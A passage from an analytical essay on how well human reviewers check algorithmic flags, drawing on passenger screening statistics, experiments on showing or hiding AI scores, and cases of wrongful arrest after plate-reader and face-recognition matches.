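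The German software misidentified people, however, whereas the system in the worked example misjudges their intentions. The government denied that its matching software was at fault and blamed the data, because most airlines did not collect dates of birth. Without a date of birth, a common name can fit many passengers. A bare name may therefore fail even as an identifier, which is much less likely with a Social Security number or a fingerprint.

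The results improved a great deal in later years.

| Period | Automatic matches | Left after review | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 to March 2019 | 94,098 | 277 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | 100,406 | 41% |

Some of the improvement may come from a change in counting. One passenger on one flight can produce several matches, and the totals for 2024 and 2025 combine these into a single case, while the 2022 figure seems to include each match separately. In June 2019 the system also started routinely checking travel documents against lists of wanted ones, and a document number is a far better identifier than a name. The EU's Court of Justice has since restricted which flights within the EU the police may screen. So we can't tell from the table how much of the change is due to better data, and the reviewers may have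 been equally careful throughout.

Austria had a similar start. According to an official reply cited by the digital rights network EDRi, there were about 490 matches a day on average in the first months of 2019, and reviewers confirmed 51 in all. If that average held throughout, they confirmed between one in 700 and one in 1,000. People also tend to lose concentration when they have to look through hundreds of files for each real match.

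Reviewers in both countries could do this work because they had a definite question to answer, whether a passenger was the person on the list. A date of birth or passport number usually settles that, and whoever listed the person has already decided why she matters. A flag from a targeting rule raises the harder question of whether an unknown passenger is doing or planning anything wrong, and there is no second record to compare her with. Targeting rules produced 4,615 of the German cases in 2025, under 2 percent. The government gives only one total for all the matches that survived review, so outsiders can't tell how many of these were among them. The German figures are therefore almost no evidence that people can correct a machine's mistakes about suspicion, though they are good evidence that people can correct its mistakes about identity.

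### What the figures leave unknown

Reviewers may have discarded some correct matches to wanted people because they couldn't confirm who the passenger was. One country told the European Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because, without more details about the passenger, confirming them would have been too much work and ultimately impossible. Counting all discarded matches as false alarms therefore understates the accuracy of the software and overstates that of the reviewers.

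Nobody can work out what share of threats a system catches from the number of people it flagged and the number that reviewers passed on, because neither number includes the threats that the software never flagged. In the worked example, the reader knows that the system missed 10 people only because the example is set up with 100 threats. A real agency learns of a missed passenger only if he later commits a crime or comes to its attention in some other way, and then only if somebody goes back to check.

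Reviewers also wrongly confirm some matches, and these cases are mostly missing from the statistics too. Germany counts a measure against a wanted person only when officers have met the passenger and established that he is the person on the list. It does not say how many passengers officers stopped and then found to be somebody else. In 2022, reviewers passed on 87,845 matches, and officers met 19,827 of the people concerned. Some of the rest had probably booked a flight and not taken it. In 2025, 76,204 of the matches passed on concerned objects, and the government has not analysed what came of them.

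Even a correct match may achieve little. By mid-August 2019, German officers had acted on 514 confirmed matches with wanted people. They made 57 arrests, while in 381 cases the alert was only a request for the person's whereabouts. The Bundesregierung's *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt* says that the government kept no systematic record of whether these actions helped to prevent or prosecute a crime.

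The people who review the matches often know no more than the public does about how those matches turned out. Staff in several countries told the Commission that they needed this feedback to improve the screening, but investigators rarely reported back. Some investigations take years, and some agencies cited confidentiality. Officials in one country thought that telling the unit the outcome of a case would be an unlawful use of personal data. An Austrian ministry told the Austrian Parliament that its unit did not process the results of investigations, so it did not know of any successes that followed from its matches.

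## Whether hiding the machine's score improves human decisions

An analyst who sees only Ruth Penhallow's name has less information than one who also sees her score of 0.91. For an ideal reasoner, having less information is never an advantage. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the theory behind this in 1951. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to define the value of a piece of information as the best average result a person could get by using it, minus the best average result they could get without it. This value can be zero but never negative, because the person can always ignore the information and make the same decision as before.

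Suppose the port gains four points for catching a smuggler and loses one for searching an innocent driver. An analyst has 400 names, 60 of them smugglers, and no other evidence. Searching everyone would gain 240 points and lose 340, so she does better by searching nobody. Now suppose she also sees the scores, and 30 of the 50 highest-scoring drivers are smugglers. Searching those 50 gains 120 points and loses 20, so having the scores improves her result by 100 points. She would still search Penhallow, who ranks 37th. Blackwell's result concerns averages and doesn't guarantee a good outcome for any one driver.

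Blackwell's result holds for an analyst who knows how reliable the scores are and combines them correctly, without effort, with everything else she knows. She must also share the goals the agency is supposed to have, so the result doesn't rebut the argument about limiting abuse. But anyone who says that hiding the score will make decisions more accurate has to identify a mistake the analyst makes with it or the effort it demands of her.

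A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The better of the two may well be the AI, so this doesn't mean people should work without it. Whether hiding the AI's score would help depends on what goes wrong when people see it, and three recent models differ on that.

### Counting the same evidence twice

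The model's score already reflects Penhallow's crossings after midnight, so an analyst who finds them in the file and treats the score as independent evidence counts them twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much it can matter to mistake repeated evidence for separate evidence. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. Considered by itself, a flag from either one means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both flag a patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if the doctor has only repeated the AI's reasoning from the same test results, her agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5 percent.

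Their model works as follows.

1. There are many small clues about the thing the human wants to estimate. She has some of them, the AI has some, and each makes an estimate by averaging its own clues.
2. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.
3. The human knows how good each estimate is and weights them accordingly, but she combines them as if there were no overlap.

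The model then compares her average squared error with and without the AI:

Error without the AI = 1 ÷ (b + h)

Error with the AI = 1 ÷ T + 2vm ÷ T², where T = b + h + m

Here b is the strength of what she knew beforehand, h is the strength of her own evidence, m is the strength of the machine's evidence, and v is the overlap. If b and h are both 1, her error without the AI is 0.500. The formula gives these errors with it:

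| Strength of the machine's evidence | One-third overlap | Two-thirds overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the human's | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Equal to the human's | 0.407 | 0.481 |

Amin and colleagues prove that a machine's advice always helps a person, however weak the machine is, if less than half of its evidence repeats hers. If more than half does, a weak machine makes her decisions worse, and the machine helps only if it is strong enough to make up for her counting the shared evidence twice. With two-thirds overlap, it needs about two-thirds as much evidence as she has to help her. Once it has about 1.1 times as much, it does better alone than she does with its help.

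This is a good reason to hide a weak score from an analyst who reads the same records as the model. But hiding the score doesn't fully remove the double counting, because the system gave the analyst Penhallow's name only because of those crossings. An analyst who thinks "the system picked her, and she travels at night" counts the same evidence twice without seeing a score.

She could avoid it if she knew which records the model had already used. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate new information from repeated information, and training AI systems to predict what people miss. Guo and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where people recruited online made decisions with the help of different AI models. The model that offered more information beyond what people were already using improved their decisions more.

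### Advice that ends the investigation

An analyst can weigh a score perfectly and still make a worse decision than she would have without it, because she stops investigating once she has seen it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who reasons without mistakes but must spend time or effort to learn anything more after reading the advice. The paper judges only the quality of her final decision and not her effort, much like a supervisor who sees only the decisions.

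If there are only two possibilities, advice never lowers the average quality of the analyst's decisions. Suppose Penhallow is either a smuggler or innocent, so the analyst's belief is a single number, the chance that Penhallow is a smuggler. She investigates while that chance is between 5 and 80 percent, drops the case if it falls to 5 percent, and orders a search if it reaches 80 percent.

A score that puts the chance at 40 percent changes where she starts, but she still investigates until she reaches one of the same two limits. If the score puts it at 95 percent, she orders the search at once, with more certainty than her own investigation would have given her. In both cases the score may reduce her work, but she does not decide on weaker grounds.

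With three possibilities, this can fail. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to choose whether to treat a patient.

| The patient's true condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, treatment helps a little | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment does harm | 60% | −3 |
| Severe, treatment helps a lot | 10% | +3 |

Leaving a patient untreated is worth zero. Without advice, the doctor orders tests before deciding. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 on average, and she puts 0.244 of effort into the tests.

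Now an AI identifies, without error, whether the patient's condition is severe. If it is, she treats. If it isn't, treatment has a two-thirds chance of doing harm and further tests are no longer worth the effort, so she sends the patient home. The average value of her decisions falls 17.6 percent, to 0.300. The doctor is better off because she saves all the effort of testing, but the low-risk patients whom the tests would have picked out for treatment are worse off.

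A bare flag is advice in this sense too, because from a list of 400 names the port's staff also learn that the system did not pick the other 99,600 drivers. One of the unflagged drivers may be not a smuggler but someone a gang is forcing to work for it. An officer with time to talk to her might notice that something was wrong. If he instead waves her through because the system, which looks for smugglers, did not flag her, he may be using his time sensibly. But he still misses her, and hiding the flagged drivers' scores would not prevent that.

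Showing analysts only the names of the people the system flags may have an advantage. A label such as "probably a paid courier" could lead an analyst to skip an inquiry they would have started with the name alone. The model doesn't guarantee this benefit, since an analyst may also decide that a name without a reason isn't worth investigating.

The treatment example proves that good advice can lower the quality of decisions, but not how often it does. Chen and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce the effect, and it disappears in some similar problems. If the task is to put each person in the right category, and effort follows the standard measure from information theory, advice can do harm only when there are four or more categories. In their example of that harm, three categories are urgent and one is routine. Advice that a case is probably routine draws attention away from the urgent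 categories, but lowers the quality of decisions by only about 0.6 percent.

They also show that where some advice does harm, making it more informative can lower decision quality at first and then raise it, since a perfect AI would leave nothing to investigate. Making advice easier to understand can also lower decision quality, because people then rely on it sooner. They recommend recording what people do after they receive advice as well as what they decide. A port could count how many records its analysts open and how many calls they make before closing a case, and see whether those counts drop when analysts are shown a score.

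### Why a cruder signal can work better

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) give a reason to hide part of a score that holds whether people react to scores too much or too little. They assume only that people react in the right direction, so that a higher score makes them more confident.

Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. An AI estimates that chance, but she trusts it too little and approves only applicants it rates at 65 percent or more. Applicants between 50 and 65 are wrongly refused. Now suppose the bank hides the percentage and tells her only whether it is at least 50. She can no longer tell an applicant at 55 from one at 95, so she must treat them alike. If the applicants in this group average 80 percent, she will approve them all, including those she used to refuse.

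The method also works on an officer who trusts the AI too much and approves applicants it scores at 40 percent. If she sees only "below 50", she can't tell those applicants from the ones at 10 percent, and she refuses them all.

Dreyfuss and Hoong reach Blackwell's conclusion that if a loan officer reacts correctly to an AI's scores, showing her everything is best. They prove that if she reacts wrongly and the designer knows what she thinks of an application, a yes/no signal with the right threshold does better than the full score. Designers usually don't know what she thinks, and then the best threshold is roughly the point at which somebody relying on the AI alone would approve the loan. Whether a yes/no signal beats the full score in that case depends on how people behave.

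In both loan examples, the cruder signal improves decisions by getting the officer to follow the machine when departing from it would have been a mistake. But supporters of identifier-only output usually want an analyst who departs from the machine when she finds a good reason.

### The loan experiment

In October and November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the method on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each specialist judged 50 real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. The lender's records showed which borrowers had repaid on time. The specialists and the AI both received each applicant's income, age, time in their current job, credit scores and loan size, but the AI also received other data.

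| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI's score was above 50% | 74% |
| The AI's full probability | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Nothing from the AI | 68% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The signal with a 50 percent threshold beat the full probability by 4 points and no AI by 6. Its lead over the full probability shrank to about 3 points when the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster with it. The signals with 30 and 70 percent thresholds were no better than no AI, so a cruder signal helped only when the threshold was well chosen.

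We can learn very little about independent judgment from these results, because once the researchers knew the AI's score, a specialist's own opinion of an application did not help them predict whether the borrower would repay. The AI alone would have been right 82 percent of the time, well above any of the groups, so the best change for accuracy alone would have been to remove the specialists. The unaided specialists barely did better than if they had approved every application, which would have been right 66 percent of the time.

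An analyst at the port differs from the loan specialists if she can telephone the flower wholesaler. A signal that makes her follow the machine more closely may then lead her to skip the call. If she has only the crossing records, she is much more like the loan specialists, and the experiment suggests that her review may add errors rather than remove them.

A list of bare names also differs from the signal that helped the loan specialists. They knew the threshold and the AI's past performance, and they received a "yes" for some applicants and a "no" for others, while the analyst receives only yeses. The port's threshold may also be too low. If catching a smuggler gains four points and a needless search loses one, a search is worthwhile only when the chance of smuggling is above 20 percent, but the average for the port's flagged drivers is 15 percent. A port that set its threshold to suit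 its staffing would have no reason to expect the gain that the loan specialists got.

The experiment also bears on whether an analyst should form her own view before she sees the machine's. The specialists usually read the application first, but in a tenth of cases they saw the AI's signal first. The researchers also varied whether the specialists had to state an estimate before seeing the second piece of information. Neither change systematically affected the decisions. That is mildly discouraging for designs that rely on the order alone, although people with evidence of their own might gain more from committing to a view early.

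Letting people choose what to see would not solve the problem either. Given the choice, 69 specialists picked the full probability, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI. Many said they would set the threshold for a yes/no signal above 50, although the signal at 70 had produced the worst results.

Other evidence goes against hiding the detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in a 2025 study of online participants who checked facts with the help of an AI, found that cruder signals were no better than full disclosure. The two experiments used different people, tasks and signals, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the results. Neither experiment settles whether designers should hide scores from intelligence analysts.

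### Ranked lists of fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint examiners do a job much closer to surveillance work. A search for a mark from a crime scene returns a list of candidate prints, usually with the most similar at the top and a score beside each one. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking affects that decision. The 23 examiners received the lists as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in an experiment, which gives the study an advantage over most others.

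Each examiner worked through 160 marks, with a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each. Across all examiners, that made 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The researchers left the true match out of most lists. In the others, they put it at or near the top or bottom and varied its position between examiners, so the same print might be first on one examiner's list and last on another's.

The examiners missed the true match between 26 and 31 percent of the time, depending on its position on the list, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. But they spent longer on a print in first place than on the same print lower down. When they made a comparison quickly, they were also more likely to miss a match that was not in first place. They seem to have used the ranking to decide where to focus their attention, and this led them to miss matches mainly when they hurried.

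False identifications were rare, 49 in all, and clustered in the first two places on the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match on a single list, which cannot be correct and was probably a mouse error. The remaining 12 showed a similar pattern.

Examiners may have picked these prints because they were at the top of the list, or because the software had put the most similar prints there and similar prints are easy to confuse. Dror and Wertheim argue that position mattered, since some false identifications came from lists that held the true match lower down. That doesn't quite rule out the other explanation, because an examiner could mistake a close lookalike for a match before reaching the real one. There were also very few such cases. The longer lists had four, and none remained after the researchers removed the probable slips.

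A second experiment deals with this better. The researchers shuffled some of the lists so that a print's place and score no longer reflected how similar it was. The 31 false identifications across all the lists, shuffled or not, still clustered near the top. Examiners also missed more true matches when the order was shuffled. But they couldn't know that the order was meaningless, so this part of the experiment tested a misleading ranking. Examiners who knew that the list had no order might have spread their attention more evenly.

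The scores had less effect than the ranking. Showing high scores as higher and low scores as lower made no clear difference to how many matches the examiners missed. A third experiment changed both the order and the scores. Neither had an overall effect on missed matches, though examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

Dror and Wertheim thought it premature to recommend practices such as giving examiners the candidates in random order, though this would be easy to do. In ordinary searches, if the software finds the true match, it usually ranks it first, so the ranking usually directs attention to the right print. Without the ranking, an examiner would have to give twenty prints equal care when at most one can match. Hiding it would reduce one cause of error, but on a busy day the extra work could produce the hurried comparisons that led to errors in the first place.

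Face searches are harder for people to review, and police have arrested innocent people after mistaken matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than the students, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Removing the score would not make two strangers' faces easier to tell apart, so the choice and training of reviewers may matter more than the display.

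A match can also influence a reviewer without a score. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some pairs came with a label showing an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings, and it made no difference whether the volunteers believed a computer or a human had made the decision. The labels changed how readily volunteers called two faces the same, but not how well they told different people apart.

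Identifier-only output still reveals the system's judgment, because a face search that returns one name has in effect labelled the pair "same person". To remove that label, the agency would have to also give reviewers some pairs that the system had judged to be different people, without saying which they were. Reviewers would then have a reason to look at each pair properly, but they would spend part of their day on pairs that the system had already ruled out.

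### When people overrule a wrong score

People don't always follow a score on the screen, even when their workplace makes it easier to do so. Staff on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of the scores it displayed. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) to find out whether the staff could tell when a score was wrong.

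The staff could recognize wrong scores at least some of the time. They were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They were doing their real job, and the errors came from a real fault rather than from an experimenter.

The staff had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a score that was far too low for a frightening report would have looked odd to them. The loan specialists could see nothing that the AI hadn't already used. An analyst who receives Penhallow's score with no records to compare it with would have less information than either group, and hiding the score would leave her with nothing to judge.

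We can learn from the fault how the staff treated wrong scores compared with right ones, but not whether they would have caught more of the dangerous cases without seeing a score.

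## Checking a name without knowing why it was flagged

An analyst who knows why the system flagged Ruth Penhallow can test that reason. If it is nine crossings after midnight, she can ask what Penhallow does at night, find the flower wholesaler and close the case. If she has only the name, she has to ask whether anything about Penhallow is suspicious, and no single fact can settle that. She can keep looking until she finds something odd, or she can assume the flag was justified and pass the name on.

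Looking until something turns up is a poor test, because innocent people's records contain oddities too. Suppose the analyst checks 20 records on each of the port's 400 flagged drivers, and each record has a 5 percent chance of looking odd when the driver is innocent. If the oddities are unrelated, about 64 percent of the innocent drivers will have at least one, or 218 out of 340. Even if all 60 smugglers have one too, an analyst who refers every driver with an oddity will refer 278 people, of whom 22 percent are smugglers, compared with 15 percent of all the flagged drivers. She will have checked 8,000 records for a small improvement, and she will have written grounds for searching 218 innocent people.

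Passing the name on is quicker and hard to criticise. To overrule the system, she would have to show that it was wrong about Penhallow, which is difficult if she doesn't know what it found.

Tax officials, police officers and border guards have all had to check names in roughly this position. Some knew why the name was flagged, and their cases help show how much the reason matters.

### Dutch childcare benefits

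The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96 percent for parents on low incomes. In 2013 the tax authorities began scoring applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

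The civil servant knew that an application had a high score for inaccuracy but was not told why. He could read the file and ask the parents for more evidence. When parents asked what was wrong or missing, the authorities consistently refused to explain, and the official handling the case could not have explained the score even if he had wanted to.

The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, before anyone had reviewed the file. During the review, a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid and stop all future benefits. An official who searches a file for anything wrong will often find an error that small. The official could also label the parents as fraudsters, however small the error. If the parents then owed more than €3,000,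 the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments.

By 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the scandal had brought down the Dutch cabinet. But hiding the reasons for the scores caused only part of the harm. Rules under which a missing signature could cost a family tens of thousands of euros would have ruined people even if officials had picked the files at random. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a motive to find fraud. Amnesty International does not blame the model for all of the harm.

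The secrecy mattered most for one risk factor, whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it received higher scores, and the official reviewing the file could not see that citizenship had affected the score. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to accept when lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score.

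An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons might have objected, but some of his colleagues were themselves selecting people by nationality, by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials who thought that way would probably have found the model's reason sensible. It would have been more useful to parents, judges and journalists, who weren't given it either.

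### Chicago's list of 426 people

In March 2013 Chicago's police department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people, whom it considered "persons of interest".

The model came from the Illinois Institute of Technology and estimated a person's risk of being murdered from two counts. The first was the number of murder victims whom police had once arrested together with the person. The second was the number of murder victims whom police had arrested together with one of the person's fellow arrestees. Neither count measures whether the person is violent. Like the Machine's numbers in *Person of Interest*, the list did not separate people likely to shoot somebody from people likely to get shot.

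Headquarters left the commanders to decide what to do about the names. In *Predictions put into practice*, a study by the research institute RAND, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) observed 48 presentations by commanders at the department's performance meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in about two-thirds of them, and senior officers discussed it and offered guidance in fewer than one in five. One piece of guidance was to stop arresting people on the list for minor offences, because they were immediately released, and to find ways of detaining them for longer.

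In interviews, commanders mostly described telling officers to make contact. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to the homes of people on the list or to other places, ten told officers to approach them if they noticed them, and five did both. One district's response fitted the prediction. The commander or a deputy visited people on the list or their families, with somebody from a non-profit organisation, to warn them that they were at greater risk of being killed.

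A third response to an unexplained name is to do very little. Many of the commanders neither searched for a reason nor treated the list as proof of anything.

To test whether the list made a difference, Saunders and colleagues needed to compare the people on it with similar people who were not. The department would not let them assign people to the list at random, but it had left off many people with high scores. The researchers weighted this group to closely match the listed people in age, race, arrest record and other respects, adjusted for the remaining differences, and compared the two groups over the following year.

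| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| At least one police contact report | 1.48 | Yes |

Being on the list did not protect people. Murders across the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the fall had already begun, since the researchers found similar drops when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started in one of the preceding months.

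The result for shooting arrests is striking but rests on small numbers, nine people on the list against five in the matched group. It was also the only clear difference among the outcomes involving gun violence, and the extra police contact did not seem to account for it. The department's explanation was that after a shooting, officers searched the list of likely victims for possible suspects.

This may have helped police catch more people who really had shot somebody, as Saunders and colleagues allow. But if officers look first at the people on a list, they will catch more of the guilty people on it than of equally guilty people who aren't, and they will also suspect more of the innocent. The study counted arrests, not convictions, so it doesn't show how many of the nine were guilty.

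The developers and the police later said that a newer version showed each person's risk factors beside the name, so that commanders could choose a suitable response. That ought to help an officer decide between a warning and an investigation. But showing risk factors would not have made the first list much better at finding victims. Three of the 426 people on it were murdered in the following year, when the city had 405 murders.

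### The American terrorist watchlist

A border guard or traffic officer who checks somebody against the US terrorist watchlist also sees who is listed but not why. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, collects names, dates of birth and other identifying details and shares them with the agencies that screen travellers and drivers. The underlying intelligence stays in a separate, classified database. When a name matches, the officer contacts the centre, whose staff help establish whether this is the person on the list. The officer may also receive instructions, such as not to arrest the person solely because of the match.

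This procedure can correct a mistake about who a person is, but not one about why they are listed. In November 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list. In January 2005 police at San Francisco's airport handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Checking her passport more carefully would only have confirmed that they had the right woman. The agent's mistake came to light when her lawsuit reached trial almost nine years later, and in 2014 a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records.

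Auditors have found many errors in the list because, unlike the officers, they could open the files. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found errors or inconsistencies in 38 percent of 105 records that the centre had already put through its own quality checks. In 2009 the inspector general examined nearly 69,000 identities that the FBI had nominated for the list and found that about 35 percent were linked to cases with no current terrorism designation. The FBI had also failed to nominate 15 percent of the people in a sample of those under investigation for terrorism.

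These audits are old, and the 38 percent figure counts errors such as a wrong date of birth even when the person belongs on the list, so it is not the share of listed people who were innocent. An officer at the border might notice a wrong date of birth, but can't tell that a case has closed.

The government has a legitimate reason to withhold the intelligence, since showing it to every traffic officer in the country would expose informants and methods. The officer's check therefore can't be the main safeguard. Somebody with access to the file has to review why the name was flagged, preferably before it goes on the list.

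### A misread licence plate

When a plate reader flags a car as stolen, the officer knows what the alert means and can usually check it by looking at the car. Denise Green's case shows how this check can still fail.

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, involved a misread license plate. Late on March 30, 2009, Green was driving her burgundy Lexus through San Francisco when a camera on a police car read a 3 on her plate as a 7. The department knew that its readers made such mistakes, and it told officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was on the wanted list before stopping a car.

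1. The officers in the camera car had an image of the plate, but it was too dark and blurred to read. They already had a suspect in custody, so they broadcast the number and described a dark Lexus.
2. They asked the dispatcher to check the number. She or he confirmed that it was wanted and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.
3. Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard this and saw Green drive past. The first three characters on her plate matched. He followed her and at one point stopped behind her at a red light, but he did not read the rest of the plate.
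4. Kim waited for other officers and pulled her over. At least four officers drew their guns. Kim handcuffed her on her knees, and officers searched her and the car.
5. Finding nothing, Kim ran her full plate number and learned that nobody had reported the Lexus stolen.

The dispatcher's check was accurate but useless, because it confirmed that a different vehicle was wanted. Only the first check could have caught the error. In the lawsuit, the city argued that this check was the job of the officers with the camera, while Green argued that Kim should have done it. No written policy settled who was responsible. Kim admitted that if he had read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds to stop Green.

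The officer did have one strong hint that the flag was wrong, since he was looking for a truck and following a Lexus. The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch made the car more suspicious, because a thief might have put stolen plates on it. Someone who already believes a flag can mistake evidence against it for a sign of another crime.

A lower court threw out Green's lawsuit because it thought Kim had made a reasonable mistake. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a jury could find otherwise. An unconfirmed alert alone was not enough to justify the stop, and the city did not dispute this. Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit treated *Green* as settled law in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024). Officers who stop a car at gunpoint on reasonable suspicion alone can now expect to face liability.

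Green estimated that the mistake lasted about 20 minutes. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports, citing her lawyer, that she needed counselling and missed several weeks of work as a driver for the city's transit system. Her case shows that knowing the reason for a flag does not guarantee that anyone will check it. But it made the failure easy to prove, because a court could ask why Kim hadn't read seven characters at a red light. Nobody could have named the one thing a Dutch official should have checked.

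### Faces marked "investigative lead only"

Police who search for a face receive a possible identity, often with a notice that it is only an investigative lead. This means the officer may look into the person but needs more evidence before making an arrest.

Robert Williams's case shows how little a warning notice on a face recognition match can achieve. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a face search on a still from the shop's video and got Williams's old driving licence photograph. Their report included a notice in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause for arrest. A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his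 home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

The line-up nominally gave the detective the second piece of evidence that the notice called for, but it repeated the software's search with a person in place of the software. The software had searched a huge number of photographs for a man who looked like the one in the video. Anybody who then compares the video with the photograph it found and five others will probably pick the same man, whether or not he is guilty. The line-up was therefore unlikely to clear him, though asking where he was on the day of the theft might have done so.

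Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and adopting new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The department also agreed to review its earlier cases, going back to 2017. The rules improve on the old notice because they address the line-up, which had made a weak lead look like proof.

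Detroit was not unusual. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 police departments that had detailed records of how they used face recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people based on a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match". The figure shows that many departments ignore the notice at least sometimes, but not how often such arrests happen, because the reporters counted departments and could study only those with good records.

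The same thing happened in New York in 2025, when police were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. A face search on a grainy video produced several candidates, including Trevis Williams, and the woman picked out his photograph. The man she described was about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and location data from Williams's phone placed him miles away at the time. Police arrested him in April and jailed him for more than two days. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

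Unlike the contractor in Detroit, this witness had seen the offender in person, so her choice was better evidence. But the software had still put someone who resembled the offender in the line-up. Williams's height and whereabouts, which should have cleared him, did not depend on his face.

The reviewing officer in these cases knows why the software picked the suspect, since resemblance is the only reason. The review goes wrong because the officer checks the resemblance again, and people who already know about a match are more inclined to see one, as in the label experiments on face pairs.

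### Whether suspicion needs an explanation

*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) describes a hypothetical tool, the Contraband Detector, that finds homes containing illegal weapons. It draws on more than a hundred variables and is right 80 percent of the time, but it displays only an address. The paper argues that a judge should refuse to issue a search warrant for that address if the police's only argument is the tool's track record.

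Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police generally need "probable cause" for such a search. Brennan-Marquez argues that this standard requires an explanation, so even an 80 percent probability is not enough by itself. On this view, the police must be able to say why the facts they observed point to a crime. The judge must be able to weigh that explanation against the best innocent account and check that it does not conflict with other legal principles.

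He distinguishes how probable a theory is from how plausible it is. A lanky eighteen-year-old with heart palpitations probably doesn't have Marfan's syndrome, a rare disorder, but the theory is plausible enough to look into because it would explain both his build and his palpitations. The detector's conclusion that a home contains a weapon is very likely true, but it isn't plausible in this sense because nobody can connect it to any fact about the home.

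It would be easy to assume that the trouble with the detector is the 20 percent of cases it gets wrong. Brennan-Marquez's argument doesn't depend on those errors, so it would survive a much better machine. He thinks that explanations do other work:

- They let a judge see whether the suspicion depends on something like race, religion or membership of a political group. The Dutch model's citizenship factor is a real example of what a bare output can hide.
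- They give the judge a specific theory to compare with the story the suspect might tell. Penhallow's flower deliveries are an answer to "she travels at night" but not to "the computer chose her".
- Officers who know that they will have to explain a search tend to be more careful before they start one.

*Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) poses a similar puzzle about a car that a model predicts, with 80 percent accuracy, is carrying drugs. Berman notes that courts have consistently found this kind of statistical evidence too general to justify suspicion of an individual. Scholars have debated that position for decades, and more accurate machines make the debate harder to avoid.

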